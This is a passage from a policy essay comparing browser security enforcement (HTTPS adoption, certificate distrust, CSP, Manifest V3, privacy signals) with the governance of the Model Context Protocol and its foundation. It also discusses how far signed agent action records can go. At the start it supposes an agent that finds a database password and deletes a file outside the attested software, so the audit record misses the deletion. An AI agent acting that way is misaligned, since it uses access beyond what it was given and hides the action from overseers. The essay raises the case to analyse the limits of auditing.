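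After the deletion, an investigator could ask the retailer for its policy and the transcript, compute their hashes and compare them with the TRACE record. A match would show that neither document had changed since the record was made. But if the retailer had lost the transcript, the investigator could not recover it from the hash and would know only that the agent had made three tool calls.

OPAQUE is right that a written policy doesn't prove which controls were in force on a given day. Its chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, also claimed in a statement to Infosecurity Magazine that if enough companies adopt TRACE, people will be able to set limits on agents and "prove what they actually did". That proof would cover only actions that go through the attested software. An agent that found a database password could delete a file without going through that software, and the record of its three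 tool calls would still be authentic but wouldn't show the deletion.

Engineers at the Internet Engineering Task Force have proposed other ways to fill the gaps. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) defines a signed format for the full messages, tool calls and reasoning text. This would give an investigator more to read than a hash, but with the same privacy problems as any full record. *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter* (Kuehlewind, 2026) proposes a working group on how people delegate tasks to agents and how others can trace the result, which could eventually produce a standard answer to the question of authority. Both were early proposals that the task force had not endorsed.

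None of these signatures can show that the deletion was safe. If the retailer's policy let the agent delete any customer's file without approval, TRACE would provide strong evidence that the agent had followed the policy. The investigator would still have to find out what the customer had asked for and whether a sensible company would have given an agent that permission.

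## Browser security policies and enforcement by default

A signed record such as TRACE helps only after an agent has acted, and only if the company running the agent chose to produce one. Browser makers have stronger control over websites because their software runs on the visitor's device and can stop a connection before any harm occurs.

### Why a browser can enforce a rule on every website

When a shopper types the retailer's address into Chrome, the retailer's server sends a certificate, a digital document that links the site's name to a cryptographic key. Chrome checks that the name matches, that the certificate is still valid, and that its signature traces back to a certificate authority, an organisation that Google trusts to issue certificates. If a check fails, Chrome shows a full-page warning instead of the site.

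The shopper can usually click through the warning, but a website can remove that option. 18F's *Tracking the U.S. government's progress on moving to HTTPS* (2017) explains that a site can use HTTP Strict Transport Security (HSTS) to instruct browsers to use only secure connections in future. A browser can also block content without asking anyone. For example, most browsers will not run an unencrypted script on an encrypted page.

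The retailer never agreed to these rules and cannot switch them off for its visitors. If it ignores them, it will lose customers, because Chrome accounts for roughly two-thirds of web browsing. Google's power is limited, though, because people who can't reach the sites they want may change browsers. Browser makers therefore tend to introduce strict rules slowly.

An agent governance toolkit provides weaker enforcement because the retailer installs it on its own servers and can loosen the rules. The shopper has no software that can refuse to deal with a badly controlled refund agent. The closest equivalent to a browser is probably the application that connects an agent to outside tools, which could refuse unverified MCP servers.

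### Encrypting the web

HTTP, the web's original protocol, sends pages unencrypted, so anyone on the route between a user and a website can read or alter them. HTTPS encrypts the connection and checks the site's identity. The Internet Engineering Task Force standardised it in 2000, but each website's owner decided whether to use it. For years few used it except for payments, where the card industry's rules required it.

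Felt, Barnes and colleagues, in *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web*, combined usage data from Chrome and Firefox with scans of web servers. In February 2017 half of the most popular sites still used HTTP by default, and most smaller sites did not support HTTPS at all. Yet the number of top sites using HTTPS by default had doubled in a year.

Figures for encrypted browsing need some care because they depend partly on how people navigate. Felt and colleagues describe two people who open the same encrypted search page and the same nine unencrypted results. One opens each result in a new tab, and 10% of that person's page loads are encrypted. The other returns to the search page between results, which raises the share to 50%.

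#### Free certificates

Before 2015 a site owner who wanted HTTPS had to buy a certificate and install it by hand. In *Let's Encrypt*, Aas, Barnes and colleagues (2019) calculate that the five largest sellers charged an average of $178 a year for a single-site certificate. Installing it often took more than an hour, and about 20% of certificates lapsed before being renewed.

Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority that issues free certificates, opened to the public in December 2015. People from Mozilla, which makes Firefox, founded it with the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and researchers at the University of Michigan. A program on the website's server requests a certificate, and Let's Encrypt typically replies with a random value to publish at the site's address. If Let's Encrypt finds the value there, it takes this as evidence that the applicant controls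 the site and issues the certificate. Certificates last 90 days, partly to encourage owners to automate renewal.

By January 2019 Let's Encrypt had issued 538 million certificates. Among sites with HTTPS, 35% of those in the top million used Let's Encrypt but only 5% of those in the top thousand did, so it helped small sites most. Many owners of small sites probably never made a decision about encryption, because hosting companies such as Wix and Squarespace built Let's Encrypt into their services and switched HTTPS on for their customers.

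A free certificate shows that someone controls a web address, not that they are honest. Aas and colleagues acknowledge that, by some measures, more than half of phishing sites, which trick people into giving away passwords, now use HTTPS. They argue that certificate authorities are badly placed to police phishing because a site's content can change long before its certificate expires.

#### The US federal mandate

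In June 2015 the White House Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to move their public websites to HTTPS by 31 December 2016. Its memorandum, *The HTTPS-Only Standard*, also requires HSTS. The memorandum describes secure connections as the internet's emerging baseline and cites the policies of popular browsers as evidence. The government was therefore partly following a private standard when it made HTTPS compulsory for its own sites.

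18F, a technology team inside the US government, measured about 1,000 main federal web addresses over the next 18 months. The share supporting HTTPS rose from around 30% to around 75%, and the share using HSTS rose from 2% to 43%. Progress sped up in December 2016, just before the deadline. But Government Technology's *More than 300 federal gov websites fail to meet domain encryption deadline* reported that some 345 sites were still unencrypted at the end of the year, including those of the Census Bureau and the Food and Drug Administration.

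18F thinks federal agencies would not have moved to HTTPS without the mandate, and points out that only about 33% of the world's top million sites supported HTTPS in October 2016, roughly where the government had started. The comparison is imperfect because federal agencies have more money and staff than most website owners, and 18F was judging a programme that its own parent agency had helped to run. But the rush before the deadline is hard to explain without the mandate. The mandate's direct effect on the rest of the web was small, since it covered only federal sites.

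#### Browser warnings

Browser makers could reach everyone else. Google changed Chrome in steps, each stricter than the last.

| Date | How Chrome treated HTTP pages |
|---|---|
| Early 2017 | Warned people entering passwords or card numbers |
| July 2018 | Labelled every HTTP page "Not secure" |
| 2022 | Offered a setting that asks permission before an HTTP connection |
| Spring 2026 | Turned that setting on for users of its Enhanced Protection mode |
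| October 2026 | Turned it on for all users, for public websites |

*Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) reports that people often missed the labels, which appeared only after the browser had connected and exposed the user's data. Some pages redirected visitors too quickly for any label to appear. The new warning appears before the browser connects, while the user can still turn back.

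Google waited to make Chrome warn about unencrypted sites by default until the warnings would annoy few people. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of Chrome page loads that were encrypted rose from 30–45% in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020 and then mostly stopped rising. In a trial of the new default, the median user saw less than one warning a week. Google also exempted private addresses, such as the settings page of a home router, because it is still difficult to get a trusted certificate for them.

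Free certificates, warnings and the mandate overlapped, so nobody can say exactly how much of the rise came from each. Aas (2025), in *A Note from our Executive Director*, claims a "leading role" for Let's Encrypt but not all the credit. The sources of growth also depended on one another. Google could hardly have warned people away from millions of small sites while their owners had to pay $178 to fix the problem. A free certificate would have been useless if browser makers had refused to trust its issuer.

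Bucknall and colleagues suggest copying all three HTTPS measures for MCP. Someone could offer free, automatic scanning of MCP servers, the official software development kits could warn when an agent connects to an unverified server, and governments or large companies could require verification for critical servers. They add that many of the security features a scanner would look for don't yet exist in the MCP specification. HTTPS, by contrast, had been ready for 15 years when Let's Encrypt made it cheap.

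### Browser makers and certificate issuers

Any certificate authority that a browser trusts can normally issue a certificate for any website. A careless authority could give a thief a valid certificate for a retailer's website, even if the retailer had never dealt with that authority. Browser makers therefore keep lists of the authorities they trust. Removal from a major list can end an authority's business, because its customers' websites stop working properly.

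Google used this power against Symantec, then one of the largest certificate issuers. Redmond Magazine's *Google To Distrust 30k HTTPS Certs in Chrome Issued by Symantec* (2017) reported that Google accused Symantec of improperly issuing 30,000 certificates. Symantec disputed this and, according to Terms.Law's *Google Will Reject Symantec's SSL Certificates* (2017), admitted to only 127 suspicious ones. Symantec held about 30% of the market, so banning its certificates immediately would have broken a large part of the web.

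Google's *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) recounts how Google's engineers and others who worked on certificates debated the remedy on a public mailing list and settled on a plan in July 2017. Chrome first stopped trusting certificates that Symantec's old system issued after 1 December 2017. In April 2018 it stopped trusting those issued before June 2016, which Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* describes as the most at risk. The last stage came with Chrome 70 that October. Businesses could use a setting to postpone the change, but only until January 2019, according to Google's *Distrust of the Symantec PKI* (2018).

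Symantec had meanwhile agreed to sell its certificate business to DigiCert for $950 million and a 30% stake in DigiCert. Google needed no court order or regulator's approval to discipline Symantec. Chromium, Google's open-source browser project, describes the decision as a consensus among browser makers, which gives it more legitimacy than if Google had acted alone. But Google had started its own certificate authority in 2017, so it was disciplining a company in a market it was entering.

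Browser makers can also act within hours. On Saturday 17 October 2026, a researcher reported that outsiders could easily work out eight private keys belonging to eMudhra, an Indian certificate authority. Anyone with those keys could have issued false certificates for other people's websites. Mozilla received the report at 20:06 and had finished blocking the affected certificates in Firefox by 22:59, according to Jackson's *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates*. Users did not have to restart the browser.

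Google blocked the same keys. The Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* then announced that Chrome would also reject any certificate that depended on eMudhra's remaining root, the master certificate behind the others, if the certificate's first public timestamp came after 16 November. Google acted because eMudhra had failed to prove that the danger was limited to the eight known keys, although Google had not shown that the remaining root was compromised. eMudhra had already decided to leave the global business.

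In *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), published on 3 December, Google's Chrome security team says it intends to stop trusting certificate authorities' keys of a common type, ECDSA P-256, on 15 March 2027. The change is part of a move towards encryption that can withstand quantum computers, and it will affect many issuers that have done nothing wrong. Sites that depend on such a key have just over three months to get a new certificate, or Chrome will show their visitors a full-page warning.

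### The dispute over Article 45

The European Union has objected to leaving such decisions entirely to browser makers. Its eIDAS regulation on electronic identification provides for qualified website certificates, which state the verified legal identity of a site's owner. National authorities supervise the companies that issue them. In 2021 the European Commission proposed requiring browsers to recognise these certificates and display the owner's identity.

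The EU had a reasonable complaint about accountability. A handful of companies, most of them American, decide which certificate authorities can do business on the web, and a European issuer they remove has no public body to appeal to. Browser makers had also stopped highlighting certificates with a verified company name, though a shopper might want to know which company is responsible for a website, especially if an order goes wrong.

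Browser makers answered that people rarely used this information. Aas and colleagues cite research showing that visitors neither noticed nor understood the different levels of identity check. A verified name can also mislead, because a thief can register a company with a respectable name.

Their more serious objection was that if the law forced browsers to trust an issuer chosen by an EU member state, that state might obtain a false certificate for someone else's website and read its visitors' traffic. Browser makers would then be unable to remove the issuer promptly. Hundreds of security researchers signed an open letter against the draft in November 2023.

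DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority that also issued certificates for the Dutch government. In 2011 an intruder used its systems to create a false certificate for Google, which someone then used to spy on people in Iran. Official supervision of DigiNotar had not prevented the breach. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar's certificates within days of learning about the false one.

The final regulation took effect in May 2024 and keeps the duty to recognise qualified certificates and display the owner's identity. Browser makers may take precautionary measures when they have substantiated concerns about a security breach involving particular certificates. They must notify the authorities, and if the supervisor investigates and upholds a certificate's qualified status, it asks the browser maker to end the measures. The regulation's preamble also says the duty should not affect browser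 makers' freedom to secure web traffic with the technology they prefer.

The EU rule did not apply to the eMudhra case, but if it had, a browser maker could still have blocked the eight bad keys within three hours. It might have found it harder to justify rejecting new certificates from a root that nobody had shown to be compromised. A security engineer would consider an issuer's unconvincing answers a good reason to stop trusting it, but a supervisor might want evidence of a breach.

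European standards writers have described an arrangement that could satisfy both the EU and browser makers. A website would use an ordinary certificate for encryption, under the browser makers' rules, and a separate qualified certificate to prove who owns the site. Browsers would have to show shoppers the owner's identity, but the issuer of the qualified certificate would have no power over the encrypted connection. Browser makers would still decide which certificates to trust for encryption, which matters most for security.

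### Content Security Policy

Encryption does not protect visitors from malicious code that a website itself sends them. If an online retailer lets customers post product reviews without filtering them properly, an attacker can hide a script in a review. Every visitor's browser will then run the script as if the retailer had written it, and the script might copy the visitor's card number. Security engineers call this cross-site scripting.

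Mozilla developed Content Security Policy (CSP), a defence that the web's main standards consortium, W3C, adopted. A website sends the browser a list of permitted scripts, and the browser refuses to run any others. Each website writes its own policy, which the browser maker's software enforces.

Many sites wrote security policies that achieved very little. In *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!*, Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues at Google (2016) searched an index of about 100 billion web pages and found policies on almost 1.7 million hosts. Many were copies, which left 26,011 distinct policies. They checked whether an attacker who could insert code into a page could get around each one.

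An attacker could bypass 94.72% of the distinct policies, and 99.34% of hosts with a policy got no protection from it against cross-site scripting. Many policies allowed any script written directly into the page, which is where an attacker's script would be. Site owners often allowed these scripts because their own pages needed them to work.

Other policies failed less obviously. The retailer might allow scripts from a reputable service that hosts code for thousands of sites. If that service also hosts a file that runs any instructions it receives, an attacker can use the file to run a forbidden script. Of the 15 outside domains that policies most often approved for scripts, 14 had this weakness.

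Weichselbaum and colleagues proposed replacing lists of approved domains with random numbers. The website would mark each genuine script with a number that changes every time the page loads, and the browser would run only scripts with the right number, which an attacker can't predict. This works well, but developers have to add the number to every script on the site.

These figures are ten years old. The HTTP Archive, which regularly scans millions of websites, reported in its *Web Almanac* (2024) that about 19% of sites sent a policy, up from about 15% two years earlier. Roughly nine in ten script policies still contained the setting that allows scripts written into the page. That share somewhat overstates the problem, because modern browsers ignore the setting when the policy also uses random numbers, but only a minority of policies did.

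Governments mostly left Content Security Policy to website owners. A simple mandate would probably have achieved little, because a site could comply by sending a policy that permits everything. Browser makers could not easily impose a strict policy either, since it would have broken a large share of existing sites. Agent toolkits have the same problem as a simple mandate, because a developer can adopt one and still set permissive rules.

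### Manifest V3 and ad blockers

A browser maker also decides what users can do to the pages they visit. People install small programs called extensions in their browsers, and ad blockers are among the most popular. In 2019 Google announced Manifest V3, a new set of rules for Chrome extensions that changed how ad blockers work.

Chrome used to let an extension examine each request a page made, such as one for an advertisement, and cancel it. Now the extension gives Chrome a list of rules in advance, and Chrome does the blocking itself. In *Agentic AI*, Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026) compare ad blockers with three other technologies meant to serve users, and note that Google also limited the number and complexity of these rules.

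Google's first reason was that an extension that can read and change all of a person's web traffic is dangerous if its maker is dishonest, or sells it to someone who is. Its second was that Chrome can apply a fixed list of rules faster than it can check every request with an extension. The second reason has some support, since research that Gamba and colleagues cite found that about 90% of the blocking rules in EasyList, the most common filter list, went unused in typical browsing.

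Critics, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, replied that the change did little to stop spying. Manifest V3 still lets an extension with the right permissions observe web traffic, which is enough for a dishonest extension to spy on users. It no longer lets extensions block requests in the old way, a restriction that affects ad blockers. The critics also noted that Google's business depends on advertising.

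Google's security reasons may have been valid despite its interest in advertising. Many malicious extensions had abused the old powers, and Apple, which relies much less on advertising, had already introduced a similar system of fixed rules in Safari. But Google was still making rules that affected its own business. Gamba and colleagues describe an earlier example in which Google and advertising associations set standards for acceptable online ads through an industry coalition, and Chrome then blocked ads that broke them. The coalition had no formal representatives of consumers or of the volunteers who maintained filter lists.

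Google loosened the limits on rules after early criticism and finished removing support for the old extensions in 2025. The best-known extension to lose support was uBlock Origin, an independent blocker that lets users write detailed rules for each site. Its developer released a simpler version for the new system, uBlock Origin Lite, which lacks some of those controls.

Ordinary users may have lost less than the critics feared. In *Privacy vs. Profit* (2025), Lukic and Papadopoulos ran old and new versions of several ad blockers on the same websites and found no statistically significant drop in the number of ads or trackers blocked. This is good evidence about typical browsing at the time of the test, but it is little evidence about whether blockers can respond as fast as before when advertisers find a new way around them, or about users who relied on the detailed controls.

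The full uBlock Origin still works in Firefox, which kept the old system alongside the new one. Brave, a browser built from Chrome's open-source code, applies community filter lists itself, without an extension. These alternatives limit Google's power, but users have to switch browsers to benefit from them.

Public authorities did not decide what an extension should be able to block, even when they made decisions about Chrome. The EU listed Chrome among the services covered by its Digital Markets Act in 2023, and in September 2025 a US judge declined to make Google sell Chrome after finding that the company had illegally monopolised online search.

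### Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control

A browser can enforce a rule only about things it can detect or block. It can refuse a connection, but it can't stop a retailer from selling a shopper's data once that data is in the retailer's database. It can only send the website a request not to sell the data, which works only if the retailer complies.

Do Not Track was such a request. Privacy researchers proposed it in 2009, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, endorsed it the following year. When a user switched on the setting, the browser added a short line to every request it sent, asking the website not to track that person. Firefox offered it in 2011, and other major browsers followed.

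No law required websites to obey the Do Not Track signal. The FTC encouraged the industry to agree on a system, and W3C set up a group of browser makers, advertisers and privacy advocates to define the signal. The group could not even agree on what counted as tracking. A 2013 California law required websites to disclose how they responded to the signal, so a site could comply by saying that it ignored the signal.

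In 2012 Microsoft decided to switch Do Not Track on by default in Internet Explorer 10. Advertisers said that the signal no longer expressed a user's choice and that they would not honour it. They stood to lose money if many people opted out, but their objection exposed a real weakness. Do Not Track only sent a request, and website operators can dismiss a request sent by default as meaningless. A browser that blocks a connection by default doesn't need their cooperation.

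The W3C group working on Do Not Track closed in 2019 without finishing a standard that websites would follow. Apple removed the setting from Safari the same year, partly because websites could use the signal to help identify people. Mozilla removed it from Firefox in 2025.

Global Privacy Control, which privacy-minded companies and researchers launched in 2020, works in almost the same way. The browser sends a short line asking the website not to sell or share the user's personal data. This time the request had legal backing. The California Consumer Privacy Act gives residents the right to opt out of such sales, and state regulations require businesses covered by the act to treat a browser signal as a valid opt-out.

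California's attorney general enforced the duty against the cosmetics retailer Sephora, which paid $1.2 million in August 2022 to settle accusations that it had sold customers' data without telling them and ignored Global Privacy Control. In 2025 the health website Healthline agreed to pay $1.55 million over similar failures to honour opt-outs. Colorado and several other states now also require businesses to accept opt-out signals.

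The legal duty is narrower than the old Do Not Track proposal. It doesn't stop the retailer from recording what a shopper does on its own site, and small businesses outside the act can ignore the signal. Enforcement is also harder than with encryption, because a browser can check a certificate in a fraction of a second, while an investigator may need months to find out what a company did with someone's data.

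For several years the law required websites to honor a privacy opt-out signal but did not require browsers to offer it. Firefox and Brave did, while Chrome users needed an extension to send it. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required browsers and mobile operating systems to include the setting, arguing that developers rather than regulators should decide how operating systems work.

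Newsom signed a narrower bill, the California Opt Me Out Act, in October 2025. From 1 January 2027, any business that makes a browser must include an easy-to-find setting that sends an opt-out signal. The browser maker isn't liable if a website ignores the signal. The act also lets browser makers keep the setting off until the user turns it on.

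## Who holds the votes over agent specifications

A company that dislikes something in MCP has fewer options than someone who dislikes Chrome's rules and can switch to Firefox. Its agents need to reach the same tools as everyone else's, so it has to persuade the people who can change the specification. Eight people have a vote, and in October 2026 Bucknall and colleagues found that all of them worked for companies with top-tier seats at the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), which houses MCP.

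### Lead maintainers and core maintainers

Suppose a consumer group wants every tool call that moves money to identify who authorised it. The group would have to convince MCP's core maintainers, who meet every two weeks to vote on changes. There are six core maintainers, and the two lead maintainers also belong to the core group. Ordinary maintainers look after parts of the project, such as a software kit or the documentation, and the core maintainers can overrule them by majority vote.

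Under Model Context Protocol's governance rules, the lead maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, can veto any decision by the other maintainers, and they appoint and remove core maintainers. The project's *Contributor Ladder*, which defines its roles, describes the lead maintainer role as "held for life". If one lead leaves, the other chooses a successor. The core maintainers choose only when no lead remains.

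The leads are supposed to step in only on contested governance questions or when the core maintainers can't reach a decision, and to explain their reasoning publicly. But even an unused veto can matter, because a maintainer who expects one may not propose the change.

Only the leads can propose amendments to the governance rules. An amendment then needs the votes of two-thirds of the core maintainers and the approval of LF Projects, the Linux Foundation company under which MCP is set up. The leads can therefore prevent a change by never proposing it, but to pass one they need at least four of the other six votes, whether or not their own count towards the two-thirds. Bucknall and colleagues' claim that only two people can decide to make the project more accountable is thus slightly too strong. The voting rule gives limited protection against leads who want more power for themselves, because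 they can dismiss a core maintainer who disagrees and appoint a replacement.

Nobody can vote out a lead for making unpopular decisions. The core maintainers can declare a lead unable to serve, and a general clause lets the project revoke a role for misconduct or long inactivity. The clause doesn't specify who would review a case against a lead.

Officially, maintainer seats belong to individuals, not their employers. In April 2026, Model Context Protocol (2026) announced that Clare Liguori, a senior engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), had become a core maintainer. If Liguori moved to a university, Liguori would keep the seat, and Amazon would have no right to name a replacement. The project also expects maintainers to put its interests above those of any employer. This expectation may affect how they behave, but outsiders can't easily check whether it does.

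### One change, from proposal to specification

In 2025 the maintainers changed how programs identify themselves to MCP servers. When a shopper's AI assistant requests access to the shopper's account on a retailer's server, the server has to identify the program making the request. MCP had relied on Dynamic Client Registration, in which the program sends its details to the server, which stores them. The server's operator has to maintain a growing database and trust the details each program sends. Many developers of MCP servers lacked the expertise to set this up correctly.

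On 7 July 2025, Carleton and Parecki proposed an alternative in *Enable URL-based Client Registration using OAuth Client ID Metadata Documents*. The developer publishes the program's details at a web address, and the server fetches them. An operator can then choose which programs to trust by their web domain. The proposal included a working prototype and a long list of risks, including its reliance on an unfinished internet draft.

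Aaron Parecki's name was on that draft as well. In October the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) took it up in its working group on OAuth, a common system for giving one program access to an account on another. Parecki (2025) attributes this mainly to the surge of interest in MCP. A privately started specification thus helped set the agenda of a much older standards body. Slides for an IETF meeting, IETF's *Client ID Metadata Document*, gave 25 November as the planned date for the draft's adoption in MCP, and the November version of MCP included the new method, less than five months after the process began.

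A newcomer would face more steps today. Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines* normally require one of the project's working groups to sponsor a proposal. Carleton and Parecki's proposal has no sponsor on record. If no sponsor appears within 180 days, the core maintainers close the proposal, although its authors can revive it later. The sponsor puts a finished proposal on the agenda of the core maintainers, who accept it, reject it or return it with comments. After acceptance, the authors write the final text. If the change affects how software visibly behaves, someone must also write a conformance test before the proposal becomes final.

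The last requirement would help the consumer group, because a rule that tool calls must name the person who authorised a payment would come with a test, which Kubernetes doesn't offer for policy enforcement. But the group would need an engineer to build a prototype and argue for the rule in meetings. Only project members can submit changes to the specification directly, and membership takes at least two months of regular contributions, so the consumer group would probably have to ask a working group's leader to submit the proposal on its behalf.

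The maintainers' roadmap could be a bigger obstacle. Proposals outside its priorities wait longer and must meet a higher standard. Because the core maintainers are responsible for the roadmap, they can in effect reject an idea without voting on it.

### What the foundation decides

The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) explained after its launch that each project makes changes under its own rules, so the foundation does not vote on MCP's text. Its Governing Board controls the budget, oversees outreach and reviews proposals for new projects. Its Technical Committee sets the requirements for those projects and examines each application.

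Companies get seats by paying for membership. Agentic AI Foundation lists the following dues for companies that already belong to the Linux Foundation.

| Tier | Dues | Seats on the Governing Board | Seats on the Technical Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platinum | $350,000 | One for each member | One for each member |
| Gold | $200,000 | One for all members together | None |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, depending on staff numbers | None | None |

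The Agentic AI Foundation's platinum members are Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its charter caps the tier at eight, and when Bucknall and colleagues checked on 6 October 2026, the cap and the members were the same as at launch. The foundation's *Members* page marks the tier "Not Available", so a competitor could not buy a place.

In February 2026, the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) welcomed 18 gold members, including American Express, JPMorgan Chase and Red Hat. At the listed price, those 18 would pay a total of $3.6 million, compared with $2.8 million from all eight platinum members. But all gold members share one board seat, and the platinum members can outvote it eight to one. The board's chair, David Nalley, presented the election of the gold representative as strengthening a "commitment to inclusive, community-driven governance".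 The seat gives gold members some say, but less than that description suggests.

The foundation also has an associate tier, whose members have no votes or seats. TechIntelPro's *Agentic AI Foundation Expands to 190 Member Organizations* lists Consumer Reports, the American product-testing organisation, among the new members, along with the US Army and several universities. Consumer Reports can follow the foundation's work, but as Gamba and colleagues observe, user and public-interest groups have no formal standing on the board.

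Three companies have more power than the other platinum members for now. The charter sets a three-year "startup period" during which any platinum member that has contributed a project can veto charter amendments, new policies, a higher platinum cap or the admission of new projects. Bucknall and colleagues name Anthropic, Block and OpenAI as the companies with this veto. If the period began with the launch, it will end in December 2028. Until then, Block could prevent the admission of a ninth platinum member even if Amazon, Google and Microsoft all supported it.

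The foundation and MCP are formally separate, but some of the same people run both. One of MCP's lead maintainers chairs the foundation's Technical Committee, and a core maintainer is its co-chair. Another core maintainer sits on both the committee and the board. This overlap helps the two bodies coordinate but makes it harder for either to check the other.

### How other bodies choose and remove leaders

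Bucknall and colleagues compared these arrangements with those of other organisations that look after shared software and protocols.

| Body | Who chooses the leaders | How leaders can lose their posts | Places for users |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | The leads serve for life and appoint the core maintainers | Leads can remove core maintainers, but nobody can vote out a lead | None |
| AAIF | Eight companies appoint one board member each, and gold members share one | No vote by the wider community | None |
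| IETF | Ten randomly chosen participants fill most senior posts | Mostly two-year terms, plus a recall procedure | None reserved, but anyone may take part |
| CNCF | Members fill most board seats, and project contributors elect two people | The comparison mentions no recall procedure | An advisory body whose chair sits on the board, and two technical committee members elected by user companies |
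| PyTorch Foundation | Members fill most board seats | In the PyTorch project, a supermajority of core maintainers can remove the lead | None as such, but associate members get one board seat |
| Kubernetes | Active contributors elect a committee of seven | Two-year terms | None reserved |

CNCF counts a company as an "end user" if it runs cloud software for its own purposes and doesn't sell it, so a retailer could qualify but its customers couldn't. Still, a retailer harmed by repeated security failures has reasons to complain, which a software vendor may not have. The AAIF has no equivalent end-user group.

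The IETF gives participants the most control over their leaders. It has no members, and anyone can join a working group. People who have attended three of the last five meetings can enter the draw for the committee that fills senior posts. Twenty eligible participants can petition for a recall, and a second randomly chosen committee can then remove a leader by a three-quarters vote.

Company staff also dominate much of the IETF's work. As at MCP, everyone formally takes part as an individual, but technology companies pay some people to take part full-time, and staff from a handful of companies have proposed many of the key protocols. Critics call this corporate capture and say that a confrontational working style drives away non-profit organisations. A study that Bucknall and colleagues cite found that the most influential tenth of contributors wrote between 32% and 42% of drafts from 2010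 to 2019.

That figure is weak evidence of capture, because a minority does most of the work in nearly every volunteer project. Attendance may matter more, because a random draw among people who can travel to several meetings a year will probably pick mostly people whose employers pay for the trips. The IETF and MCP may therefore have fairly similar leaders, with the main difference being that other participants can remove the IETF's.

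PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building AI models, is the closest comparison, since it also has a lead maintainer without a fixed term. Its core maintainers can remove that person by a supermajority vote. MCP could adopt the same rule without changing how it makes technical decisions, but under its current rules the leads themselves would have to propose it.

### Two decisions about security

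The maintainers' power is clearest where a safer rule would have required other people to spend time or money. When the maintainers adopted the new registration method, they kept the flawed old one as a fallback, and they marked it as deprecated only in July 2026. According to Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026), the core maintainers may remove the old method from the specification starting with the first version released on or after 28 July 2027.

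At least two years will have passed between the proposal for a better method and the end of the old one. That isn't especially slow for software, since Kubernetes took about sixteen months to remove its flawed pod control after deprecating it. People could reasonably disagree about whether MCP should have moved faster. But waiting saved work for the companies that run servers and left the risk with the people whose accounts those servers protect, who had no representative in the discussion.

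In the other decision, Anthropic responded to OX Security's April 2026 disclosure by leaving developers of the host application, the program in which the agent runs, responsible for safeguarding the file that starts an MCP server on a user's own computer. An update to MCP's security policy then clarified that position. Under one proposed repair, the official software would have started only servers with a published, approved description. A practical argument against this was that every author of a local server would have had to publish a description and every host application would have had to check it.

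Anthropic had given MCP to the foundation four months earlier, but it was still Anthropic that answered. The decision also left host developers responsible for adding safeguards, and nobody tests whether they do. MCP's current procedure requires no conformance test for proposals that only recommend ways to make an implementation more secure, so a developer can skip the safeguards and still follow the specification.

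Neither decision shows that the maintainers abused their power, and Bucknall and colleagues do not claim that they did. Their concern is that the structure allows the leads to block a feature that helps a competitor, or delay a security measure that would be expensive for their employers, while outsiders have no vote to oppose them.

### By the people or for the people

Political scientists distinguish three kinds of legitimacy that can be used to judge such arrangements. Fritz Scharpf, writing about the European Union, separated input legitimacy, which comes from giving the people affected a say, from output legitimacy, which comes from decisions that serve them well. Vivien Schmidt later added throughput legitimacy, which depends on whether the process in between is open and accountable.

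MCP has some input legitimacy because outsiders can propose changes and see them adopted. It would have more if someone represented the people who bear the risks. Its throughput legitimacy is mixed. The project develops its specification in public, requires maintainers to record their decisions and the discussions behind them, and expects whoever writes a proposal to include dissenting opinions. People who follow this process can learn why the maintainers made a choice, but they have little power to change it.

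Bucknall and colleagues do not assess MCP's output legitimacy, which would require measuring results. To evaluate the registration change, researchers could in 2027 repeat Zhou and colleagues' survey of servers and see whether flaws had become rarer. A large fall would be good evidence that the maintainers' gradual approach had worked.

Results probably matter more for a technical specification than for a parliament. A shopper whose refund reaches the right account has little reason to care who wrote the rule. But neither shoppers nor most retailers can tell whether a different rule would have prevented more theft, so they have to rely on the people who chose it. This reliance makes the process important because, as Schmidt argues, an unaccountable process can undermine confidence in good decisions as well as bad ones.

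### Speed, coherence and the right to fork

Defenders of concentrated control can argue that a young specification needs a few people with a clear idea of its purpose. The failure of the OSI networking standards, whose committees tried to satisfy everybody, supports this argument. So does the registration change, because MCP's maintainers planned to publish the new method about seven weeks after the IETF's working group agreed to start work on the draft it is based on.

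But the maintainers added the new method quickly and were slow to remove the old one, because removal depends on thousands of developers whom they don't control. Concentrated authority doesn't solve that problem. A small group can put security first, but its size doesn't ensure that it will. In the case of local servers, the people in charge could have written a stricter rule into the specification but decided against it.

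Modest checks on a project's leaders would do little harm to a specification's coherence. An elected committee has overseen Kubernetes, and PyTorch's maintainers can remove their lead, yet neither project puts every technical question to a vote.

The startup period in the AAIF's charter expires, but Bucknall and colleagues found no end date for any other part of the structure. MCP's leaders may still share power once growth slows, but waiting may make reform harder. Manik Surtani, the AAIF's chief technology officer, writes in *Catch Them Early* (2026) that neutral governance is easy to set up while a project is young and becomes "adversarial" when someone adds it later. Surtani was arguing for admitting young projects sooner, but the same reasoning suggests that MCP should get its checks now.

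Another common defence is that unhappy users can fork MCP, which its Apache licence allows. But a fork would start without any servers, and most of the large companies that might support it already back MCP through the AAIF. Surtani himself warns companies that taking part now is cheaper than "a fork later".

The threat of a fork may still restrain the lead maintainers a little, but the right to fork mainly protects companies that already have seats. If the maintainers openly favoured one company's models, Google, Microsoft and Amazon could probably launch a credible rival specification together. A single retailer couldn't, and its customers don't write agent software.

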